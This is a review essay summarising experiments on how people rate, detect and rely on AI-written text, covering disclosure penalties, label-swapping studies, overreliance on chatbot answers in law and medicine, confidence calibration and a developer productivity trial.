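In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT-4o and three specialist lawyers answer the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real questions from a Reddit forum. Adults in the UK then rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. Among 50 people who did not know who had written the answers, ChatGPT averaged 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. In a repeat with 78 new participants, ChatGPT again scored higher, 7.08 to 6.82. The preference for ChatGPT's answers seems real but modest, and people said they would be fairly confident acting on either.

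Length doesn't explain the result, because the lawyers wrote more (170 words on average, against 124). Simple wording doesn't explain it either, because ChatGPT's answers scored as harder to read on a formula based on long words and long sentences. This fits poorly with Oppenheimer's finding that plainer words make an author seem more intelligent. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also point out that lawyers tend to hedge and rarely fit their advice into one paragraph, whereas ChatGPT readily produces a confident, well-organised one. The lawyers were unpaid and nobody edited their prose for style, so their answers don't represent the profession's best work.

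Nobody checked whether the advice was right, so the experiment can't establish overreliance. The answers sometimes conflicted. One question came from someone whose council had rejected a coloured metal fence and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its colour or material, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer was right, a reader who followed ChatGPT may have given up a legal fence.

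The ratings also concern hypothetical neighbours and landlords, so they may not match what people would do in a real case. Someone who gives a rating of 7 out of 9 might still ring a solicitor before spending any money, as several of the answers recommended. Some people would act on advice they had rated lower, because it was free and in front of them.

### Whether expertise protects a judge

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) tested whether trained readers are harder to impress than laypeople when judging literary prose. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from US master's programmes in creative writing, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages by each author. The writers and 131 lay readers then compared pairs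 of human and AI passages without knowing which was which. Three writers and five laypeople voted on each pair, and no writer judged their own work.

The writers chose the human passage as better written in 82.7% of pairs, and the laypeople chose it in 44%. The writers also agreed with one another much more about writing quality, with agreement between 0.41 and 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22 among the laypeople (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Laypeople often praised a passage for flowing well or being easy to follow. One complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, a novelist famous for very long sentences.

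Expertise seemed to matter much less after the researchers trained GPT-4o further on the complete works of 30 of the authors, a process called fine-tuning. When they repeated the comparison, the writers now preferred the AI passage in 62.2% of pairs and the laypeople in 68.9%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés and overwrought phrases that had let the writers recognize the AI passages.

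The experts may have been responding correctly to better work. A literary passage has no answer key, and the blind judgment of trained writers is about as good a measure of its actual competence as anyone has. By that measure, the fine-tuned model wrote better passages, though it had the advantage of learning from each author's whole output while the human writers worked from 20 extracts. The result could also mean that the experts had relied on a few telltale signs of AI writing and could not judge well without them. Some of the writers were less sure of their judgments. In interviews after the reveal, one worried about having looked "primarily for just readability", which is the standard the laypeople had used.

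Legal judgments are easier to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, on the 2025 examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, with the help of a real examining committee. The chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and lawyers who want to join it must write a judgment on a set case. Confidentiality rules prevented a blind study, so the committee knew that AI had written the texts. Even so, the judgments looked formally correct and well written at first, and the committee, too, initially had the impression that they were legally valid.

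The jury then gave GPT-4.1 37 points out of 100, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, with a pass mark of 50. All three got zero for their use of legal provisions. The jury found citations of articles that don't exist and a legal problem that GPT-4.1 had invented. Knowing the source may have made the jurors stricter, though they denied it. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to mark the same judgments and gave it the correct legal analysis. It awarded 88, 90 and 85 points, which is closer to the jury's first impression than to the jury's marks.

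The marking exercise was careful, but the paper mentions that first impression only in passing and doesn't report how many jurors shared it or for how long, so this evidence is anecdotal. It suggests that the jurors' expertise protected them much less when they glanced at the page than when they read closely against a marking scheme, so a busy lawyer skimming a draft can be too trusting as well.

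### Newer comparisons

Scientists who apply for funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) must submit a data management plan. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 expert raters judged plans by a GPT model, plans by a Llama model and human-written examples provided by the agency. The odds of a more satisfied rating were about seven times higher for GPT's plans than for the human ones, and about nine times higher than for Llama's. The raters generally placed the human plans between those of the two models, so they did not simply prefer AI writing.

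Humans did better in *EuroExec* (2026), where experts ranked responses to decision tasks for European executives. The responses came from six frontier models and a human expert, whose response ranked first 74% of the time. The models worked from a single prompt without tools or files, so the result applies to unaided chatbot answers and may understate how well the same models perform as agents.

Comparisons like these mix the quality of the writing with the quality of the ideas. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) comes closer to separating them by having raters compare scientific texts with versions that a language model had been told to improve. The raters tended to prefer the AI versions, most strongly for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. They disagreed most about trustworthiness and authenticity, with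 some strongly favouring the AI versions and others the originals. If the model didn't change the science, most of the preference must come from the wording. Such rewriting could help scientists with sound results and clumsy prose, but it could also make poor results more appealing.

### Recognising AI text

People can prefer AI work even when they suspect that AI made it. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators compared AI answers with real answers from an online platform. They judged the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. They answered both questions on the same screen, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

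In the legal study, a separate group of 110 people guessed whether each answer came from ChatGPT or a lawyer. Given one answer from each, they would rate the lawyer's as more likely to have come from a lawyer 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the medical study, participants guessed correctly 50% to 53% of the time, depending on the type of answer. Their confidence was very poorly calibrated, averaging about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

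Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 recent studies of whether people can distinguish AI-generated text, images and voices from human ones. Seventeen concluded that people did no better than chance, and six concluded that they did better. For text, only 2 of 24 accuracy estimates were clearly above 50%. This count understates how well people did, because Ramos calculated the uncertainty from the number of raters and ignored how many texts each one judged. For example, two admissions raters spotted AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their results were counted as statistically compatible with guessing.

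Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) conclude in *Can Humans Tell?* that people cannot distinguish machine-written news from human-written news, based on 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people. Their evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests. About 98% of the texts were machine-written, so if participants saw the texts in that proportion, fewer than 50 judgements were of human writing. The figures are also inconsistent, because the paper states that every participant judged at least five texts, which would give more than 5,000 judgements. The models were old as well, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o.

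Another study of AI-written news, *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), tested separately whether participants could identify who wrote a text and whether they could judge if it was true. For truthful AI texts, they identified the source correctly 44.6% of the time and judged the text legitimate 65.8% of the time. For fake AI texts, they were right about the source 58.6% of the time and about legitimacy 75.1% of the time. Readers who can't tell whether a machine wrote an article may still judge fairly well whether to believe it.

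The strongest contrary evidence comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), in which freelancers judged whether short non-fiction articles were written by a human or by AI. Half were by journalists and half by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's o1-pro. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Five who often used it for writing did far better, and their majority vote was wrong on only 1 of 300 articles, even though some had been rewritten to disguise their origin.

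The frequent users looked for overused words such as "testament" and "crucial", formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The others tended to take any fancy vocabulary as a sign of AI. Russell and colleagues found one person in their initial group who was excellent at detecting AI text, then recruited four more with a similar background. They also did well, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But five people are a small sample, and one of them caught only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones.

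The ability to spot AI writing may not carry over from one generation of models to the next. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, tested 3,824 people on pairs of short answers to questions about characters' behaviour in stories, one answer by a person and one by a GPT model. They measured performance with *d′*, which is 0 for guessing and rises as people get better at telling the two apart. When people had to pick out the human answer, *d′* was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. When they had to pick out the AI answer, it was 1.36 against GPT-4 and 0.77 against GPT-5. Frequent chatbot users were better than others at picking out GPT-5's answers, which fits the result from the freelancers, but they were no better at picking out the human ones.

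A simple statistical model that used features such as length, punctuation and typing errors could still distinguish GPT-5's answers from people's with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4's. GPT-5 was also much better than people at telling the two apart. Most human readers made little use of the remaining clues. Typing errors and punctuation can help readers identify the author, but they have little to do with whether an answer is right.

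## Experiments in which people are told that AI was used

In a labelling experiment, researchers give everyone the same text but tell some participants, chosen at random, that a person wrote it and others that an AI system did. Because the words are identical, any difference in ratings beyond chance comes from the label. This is the most direct way to measure the disclosure penalty, but it can't show whether the penalty is deserved. For *Know Your Author* (2026), an AI system wrote two short pieces of fiction, which the researchers randomly labelled as human-written or AI-written, or left unlabelled.

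For creative writing the penalty is small and hard to remove. *The authenticity penalty* summarises 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated writing 6.2% lower on average (0.24 standard deviations) when they believed that AI had written it or helped. A randomly chosen rating of supposedly human work would be higher than one from the other group about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no penalty. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (2026) reports that the researchers tried several remedies suggested by earlier work and that none removed the penalty.

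In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated ChatGPT's advice as less effective and lower in quality when they knew ChatGPT had written it than when they thought another online worker had. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that disclosing AI assistance lowered quality ratings for both essays and stories, especially when AI had generated some of the content.

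### Swapping the labels

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. For *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026), Haverals and Martin took 30 of these versions from the English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the plainest version of the story in the same 30 styles. In 2025 they asked 556 people and 13 language models which of two passages fitted each style better. Some saw no author names, some saw the true names, and some saw the names swapped.

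| Share choosing GPT-4's passage | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

People chose GPT-4's passages 13.7 percentage points more often when the passages were labelled as human-written than when they were labelled correctly. The gap was 34.3 points for the 13 AI models, and every model showed a larger gap than the people did. In a further test, 14 models judged passages written by all 14 of them, and the gap was 25.8 points.

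The human label also named Queneau, so the 13.7 points for people may partly reflect deference to a famous author rather than to a human one. Haverals and Martin got much the same result when they repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but they repeated it only on AI models.

One of the styles bans the letter "e". The human version obeys the rule, and GPT-4's breaks it nine times. People chose GPT-4's version less often when it was labelled as human-written (6 of 33) than when it was labelled correctly (12 of 31). The models chose it much more often under the human label (23 of 36, compared with 11 of 38). With so few people, the drop in their choices may be chance. Still, there is no sign that the human label made people more likely to choose the faulty version when they could check the work by looking for a letter.

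Swapping the authorship labels reversed the models' choice in 32.5% of 5,846 paired judgements, and their stated reasons changed too. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science-fiction version when the labels were true, but called the same words excessive when the labels were swapped. Telling a model who wrote an essay may therefore bias how it marks the essay.

### The penalty on authors

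People also think less of the person behind the work. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every one, participants had less trust in people and organisations that disclosed using AI than in those that did not. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), trust was 16% lower among students when a professor used AI for grading, 18% lower among investors when a firm's ads disclosed AI use, and 20% lower among clients when a graphic designer disclosed it. Trust still fell when participants were told that AI had only proofread the text or that a human had reviewed it.

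The drop in trust appeared whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and it was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. *The Transparency Dilemma* attributes the drop to people seeing AI use as less legitimate, meaning that it departs from what they consider the proper way to do the work.

Colleagues also judge AI users harshly. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had help from AI, from a co-worker or from no one. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes the four experiments in detail.

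Help from either AI or a co-worker makes finished work a weaker sign of the employee's own ability, so readers who value work as evidence of skill and effort should discount it in both cases. The larger discount for AI needs another explanation, unless readers assumed that the AI had done more of the work.

In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of Python code and told some of them that its author had used AI. Those told this rated the author's competence 9% lower than the others did, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers.

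The penalty for using AI depends on the task and on who is judging. Reif and colleagues had 1,718 people act as hiring managers, with pay that depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it, while those who used it often were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. In another experiment, there was no penalty when the task was digital and suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails, and AI users even seemed slightly better suited to it. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* similarly reports that people were criticised far less for using AI to write code or organise schedules than for using it in social tasks.

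### Readers who are told nothing

In ordinary life, people seldom say they used AI. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) tested what readers assume when nobody mentions AI. In November 2024 they asked 647 American adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a cover letter from a job applicant. ChatGPT-4o had written all the emails. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity, intelligence and diligence, which the researchers combined into a score with an average of about zero.

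| What participants were told | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| AI wrote the entire message | −0.94 |

The gap between the two definite labels is 1.69 standard deviations, about seven times the penalty on creative writing. But people who were told nothing rated Alex as highly as those told that Alex wrote every word.

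Zhu and Molnar also estimated how suspicious people were when told that it could be either. They assumed that such readers average the two definite impressions, weighted by how likely they think each one is. The implied probability that AI wrote the message is then

*p* = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.19

In the same sample, 45.7% said they had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. This doesn't show that 19% is too low, because the 45.7% counts people, not messages, and includes those who used a chatbot only for editing. The ratings from the group who were told nothing are stronger evidence of naivety, because they imply no suspicion.

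Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that a repeat seven months later, with 654 people and new messages, including an apology by text and a dating profile, gave the same results. In The Conversation, Molnar adds that people who used AI at least every other day penalised its use slightly less when told about it, but were no more likely to suspect it. Both experiments used imaginary senders and messages written entirely by AI, so the penalty may be much smaller when a real friend uses AI to lightly edit an email.

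In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long et al. showed public health messages to 1,500 people, who also did not suspect AI in professional-quality content unless told. Disclosing the use of AI at the start made the messages less credible, and people retained 17% less of the information. Disclosing it afterwards avoided this but substantially damaged trust in the source.

### An exception among researchers

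*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result in a study of 69 readers with a background in machine learning or related fields. The study used abstracts from 150 research papers that predate ChatGPT. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, edited each abstract and also wrote a new one from the full paper. Some readers knew which version they were rating, and 33 had to guess. Those 33 guessed correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would give with three options.

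When readers could then choose among all three versions, those who had been told the sources picked the AI-edited one 55% of the time, so knowing that AI had edited it did not put them off. Those who had guessed the sources showed no significant preference.

Knowing the source was also associated with more trust. On a scale from −2 to 2, trust in human abstracts averaged 0.78 among readers who knew the source and 0.38 among those who had to guess. For AI-edited abstracts, the averages were 0.83 and 0.28. For abstracts written entirely by AI, they were nearly the same, at 0.54 and 0.51, although Akpinar and colleagues suggest that disclosure itself builds trust even in these abstracts.

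Having to name the source may also have made the guessers unusually wary, turning them into what Akpinar and colleagues call "authenticity detectives". The gap may therefore reflect the effect of guessing more than the benefit of a label. Every participant had used language models, and most other experiments find a weaker penalty among people who are comfortable with AI.

### Liking the work and marking it down

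Many people prefer AI work when they rate it blind, but the same work gets lower ratings when it is labelled as AI-generated. These results are compatible because blind experiments compare different texts, while labelling experiments test how people's beliefs about a text affect their rating of it. The halo study found both effects. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's passages 55.3% of the time. Accurate labels lowered that share by 7.5 points, which put the passages slightly behind. AI work that starts with a bigger lead can stay ahead even when it is labelled.

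The label also affects how people judge the effort behind a text. Someone who reads a thank-you note without knowing its source assumes that the friend took some trouble over it, and learning that AI wrote it removes that assumption. In the second Michigan experiment, participants' estimates of the sender's effort, and of how well the message reflected the sender's feelings, statistically accounted for the whole penalty. Marking the sender down is reasonable in such cases, because the note was supposed to show effort and took little. A penalty is harder to defend in the halo study, where the only question was which passage fitted the style.

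### Why authors hide their use of AI

Alex lost nothing by staying silent, and workers seem to understand this. In another experiment by Reif and colleagues, 497 people imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary dashboard at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to think them lazier and less competent, and said they would be less likely to mention the tool.

The main deterrent is exposure. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when the user admitted it. Suppose that admitting it costs *D* in trust and exposure costs *E*. An author who cares only about trust does better on average by hiding it whenever

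chance of exposure < *D*/*E*

If being exposed reduces trust one and a half times as much as admitting AI use, authors who hide it lose less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three. Most readers are poor at recognising AI text, so the chance will often be far lower. Under voluntary labelling, authors who admit using AI therefore lose trust, while readers go on treating unlabelled work as human.

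### Whether labels help people tell right from wrong

A label that gives only the source goes on good and bad AI work alike. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time, and the label leads readers to reject one answer in ten regardless of its content. Out of 1,000 answers, they reject 98 right ones and 2 wrong ones. The answers they accept are still 98% right, so they lose useful work without gaining accuracy.

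An AI label can help people judge the quality of work if human and AI work differ in reliability, though on some tasks the label may now be a reason to trust the work more. It can also help if it prompts people to check the work. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) compared news articles with no AI disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Not every disclosure lowered trust, and about two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. But in interviews, readers said they checked sources mainly because the topic interested them, with their trust in the article the next most important factor.

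Little direct evidence shows that labels improve judgement. Most of these experiments measured liking or trust, often for work that has no right answer. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study by Walker and others in which students preferred correct AI answers when the source was hidden but favoured human experts once they saw labels, so a label can make people less likely to prefer good answers. More encouragingly, readers in the abstracts study who knew the source commented less on style and more on missing results and numbers, though this doesn't show that they judged the research more accurately.

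A label about the particular answer, such as a warning that the model was unsure, would be more useful. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a warning appears on 50 answers, including 10 of the wrong ones. A reader who carefully checks those 50 will find 10 errors, compared with an average of one in 50 answers chosen at random.

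## Experiments on spotting errors and acting on AI answers

When a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often people accept a wrong answer from an AI system. This measures overreliance directly, which ratings of trust or quality cannot do. Researchers can also count how often people reject a correct answer, a mistake that can do as much damage when the model is more likely than the user to be right.

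### What people think a model knows

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared how well people and models can tell when the model is right. In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with an answer and an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's own confidence, which users don't normally see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, and for trivia questions, it was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false.

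The *calibration gap* is the difference between how well people's confidence matches the model's accuracy and how well the model's own confidence does. To measure it, the researchers sorted the confidence scores into bands and computed an average error for each side:

calibration error = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) × |average confidence in band *m* − share right in band *m*|

where *n*ₘ is the number of answers in a band and *N* is the total. Suppose someone gives 30 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 18 of them (60%) are. The same person gives 10 answers a 50% chance, and 5 are right. The error is ¾ × 30 + ¼ × 0, or 22.5 percentage points.

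The *discrimination gap* is the difference in how well people and models separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUC measures this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Someone who gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, when 60% are right, has no calibration error but an AUC of 0.5, so their confidence doesn't help find the errors.

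| AUC | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People did only slightly better than guessing. Their calibration was also much worse than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. In an announcement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls this a "disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

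The calibration result depends heavily on which questions people saw. The researchers chose many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. A person who expects a chatbot to be right 85% of the time would look badly overconfident in this experiment but might be well calibrated in everyday use. The choice of questions doesn't as easily explain why people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a high error rate doesn't prevent them from noticing which answers are wrong.

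In a second experiment, 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, even though the answer was the same. The extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the version with no explanation.

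### Stated uncertainty

People were least confident in an answer when the model's explanation began "I am not sure", more confident when it began "I am somewhat sure", and most confident when it began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a model's wording always matched its internal confidence. They kept only the judgements in which the two happened to agree, and found that both gaps narrowed.

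Knowing when to doubt the model did not make people's own answers more accurate, however. In the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. This is probably because people who doubt the model's answer still do not know which of the other options is correct. A warning that the model may be wrong is more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask an expert.

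Even if a model reports its confidence faithfully, its warnings can only be as reliable as its ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published AUCs for models' confidence on realistic factual questions and finds that most are between 0.70 and 0.85. It gives the example of a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of answers wrong. To cut that error rate to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model would have to withhold more than half of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, users would get fewer than 375 of the 750 right ones, along with up to 20 wrong ones.

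### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested what else might help. In August 2024 they asked 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Participants saw an answer attributed to a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers prepared the answers with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

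| What came with the answer | Accepted it when right | Accepted it when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made them more likely to accept right answers and 10 percentage points less likely to accept wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers was high throughout, partly because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the differences between the rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

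Sources seem to help most when people open them, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The links may not explain the whole difference, because people who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant ones could make matters worse, since simply having links raised people's confidence in their final answer even when Theta was wrong.

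Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the one about Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at just under half. People accepted 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions were accidental and affected only three questions, which may have been easier to doubt for other reasons. Still, people accepted most of these answers, even though the explanations were under 180 words and a little arithmetic or a second reading would have exposed the errors.

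The best way to present an answer also depends on how often the model is right. If the acceptance rates in the table stayed the same, people would be most accurate with sources alone when the model was right less than about 57% of the time. Above that, they would do better with both an explanation and sources, because accepting right answers would matter more than rejecting wrong ones. With a model that is right 95% of the time, they would get 77% of questions right with both and 71% with sources alone, far below the 95% they would get by accepting every answer. People would presumably trust such a model more as they got used to it, but if they didn't, misplaced doubt would cause more errors as models improved.

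### Using a chatbot for medical advice

Theta's users received a finished answer to a set question. In ordinary use, people also have to explain their problem to the model and pick out what matters from its reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in Nature Medicine, tracked information through the whole exchange.

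Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each. The options ran from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could explain the symptoms. Between August and October 2024, 1,298 people in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of these scenarios. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind.

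The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. They counted an answer as correct on conditions if it named at least one condition from the doctors' list.

| Named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model during a chat with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User after the chat | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

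The first drop, of about 26 points on average, happened during the conversation. The researchers read 30 of the chats and found that 16 users had left out important details in their first message, though seven added some later. A doctor would normally ask for the missing details, because patients often don't know which symptoms matter. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

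The second drop, of at least 34 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, of which 34.0% were correct. Users named 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose from the model's suggestions only slightly better than someone picking at random. Part of the drop may reflect users' shorter lists, since naming more conditions gives more chances to include a correct one.

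The control group was better at naming a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds of doing so. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of action, which is arguably what matters most to a patient. Participants chose the right action in about 43% of all responses, compared with 20% for guessing. The models on their own chose it 56.3% of the time, so many patients would have received the wrong advice even if they had an ideal conversation with a model and trusted it completely.

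Overreliance cannot explain most of the failure to name relevant conditions. A user who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have named a relevant one about 69% of the time, twice as often as the actual users did. Trusting the model more would have helped users name conditions, but they would still have forgotten to mention some symptoms. People need to know what to tell the model and how to weigh its answers, and telling them to be more sceptical does not teach them how to do either.

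The participants were playing a role, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. But high scores on medical tests are weak evidence that they do. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the conditions in a scenario, while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The problem also didn't appear when a language model played the patient, since these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

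### Clinicians with AI advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. For example, a radiologist might report a tumour because the software marked one, even though the scan does not show it. Novices have less knowledge to help them spot a wrong suggestion, so one would expect them to be more vulnerable than experienced staff.

Research on clinicians also points to the opposite problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and another in which physicians with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than physicians without one. In both studies, the AI alone did better than the clinicians with its help, so the clinicians must have lost more right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones. They either overruled the AI when it was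 right or, in the second study, perhaps never got the right answer out of it.

Average scores like these don't show how often clinicians accepted wrong advice, or whether experienced clinicians did so less often. A hospital therefore can't tell from the combined accuracy of its doctors and software whether its senior staff would catch a bad recommendation. To find that out, an experiment has to plant errors, as *EduPanel* did with education experts.

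### Judging one's own work with AI

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge their own performance on a task done with AI. In the study, 246 Americans answered 20 logical reasoning problems from the entrance test for US law schools. They had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open beside each problem and had to consult it at least once before answering. Afterwards they estimated how many problems they had got right.

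| | Problems out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People without AI, from an earlier study | 9.45 |
| Participants with GPT-4o | 12.98 |
| GPT-4o alone | 13.65 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 16.50 |
| Participants' estimate of GPT-4o's score alone | 17.74 |

AI seems to have helped a great deal, although the comparison group was a separate sample of 3,543 people rather than a randomly assigned one. Participants still overestimated their own scores by 3.5 problems. They overestimated GPT-4o's score by about 4, so much of their overconfidence may have come from trusting the model too much. They also scored slightly below GPT-4o alone, so on balance their own contributions lowered their scores.

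In similar tests without AI, the best performers usually underestimate themselves a little. Here, even the 22 top scorers thought they had got 17.7 right when they had got 16. People who knew more about AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately, so technical knowledge of AI does not guarantee that someone will notice its mistakes.

One reason may be that participants did little to test the answers. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes this research as two experiments with about 500 people, who were promised extra pay for judging their performance accurately. Most rarely sent ChatGPT more than one message per problem, and many just pasted in the question, which teaches a user little about where the model is weak.

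People who use AI do not always overestimate their performance. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 learners predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and all five groups guessed too low on average. Learners without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions and those with an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53, a difference that could easily be due to chance. How accurately people judge themselves evidently depends on the task and how they are asked, so the law-school result does not necessarily apply to everyone who uses AI.

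### Developers who thought they were faster

Experienced professionals can misjudge the benefit of AI on work they know very well. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial reported by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers measured

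*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time without) − 1

so a negative *S* means that AI saved time. Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact *S* was +19%, with a 95% confidence interval from +2% to +39%. A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, and the developers thought it had taken 80. Outside experts did even worse, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

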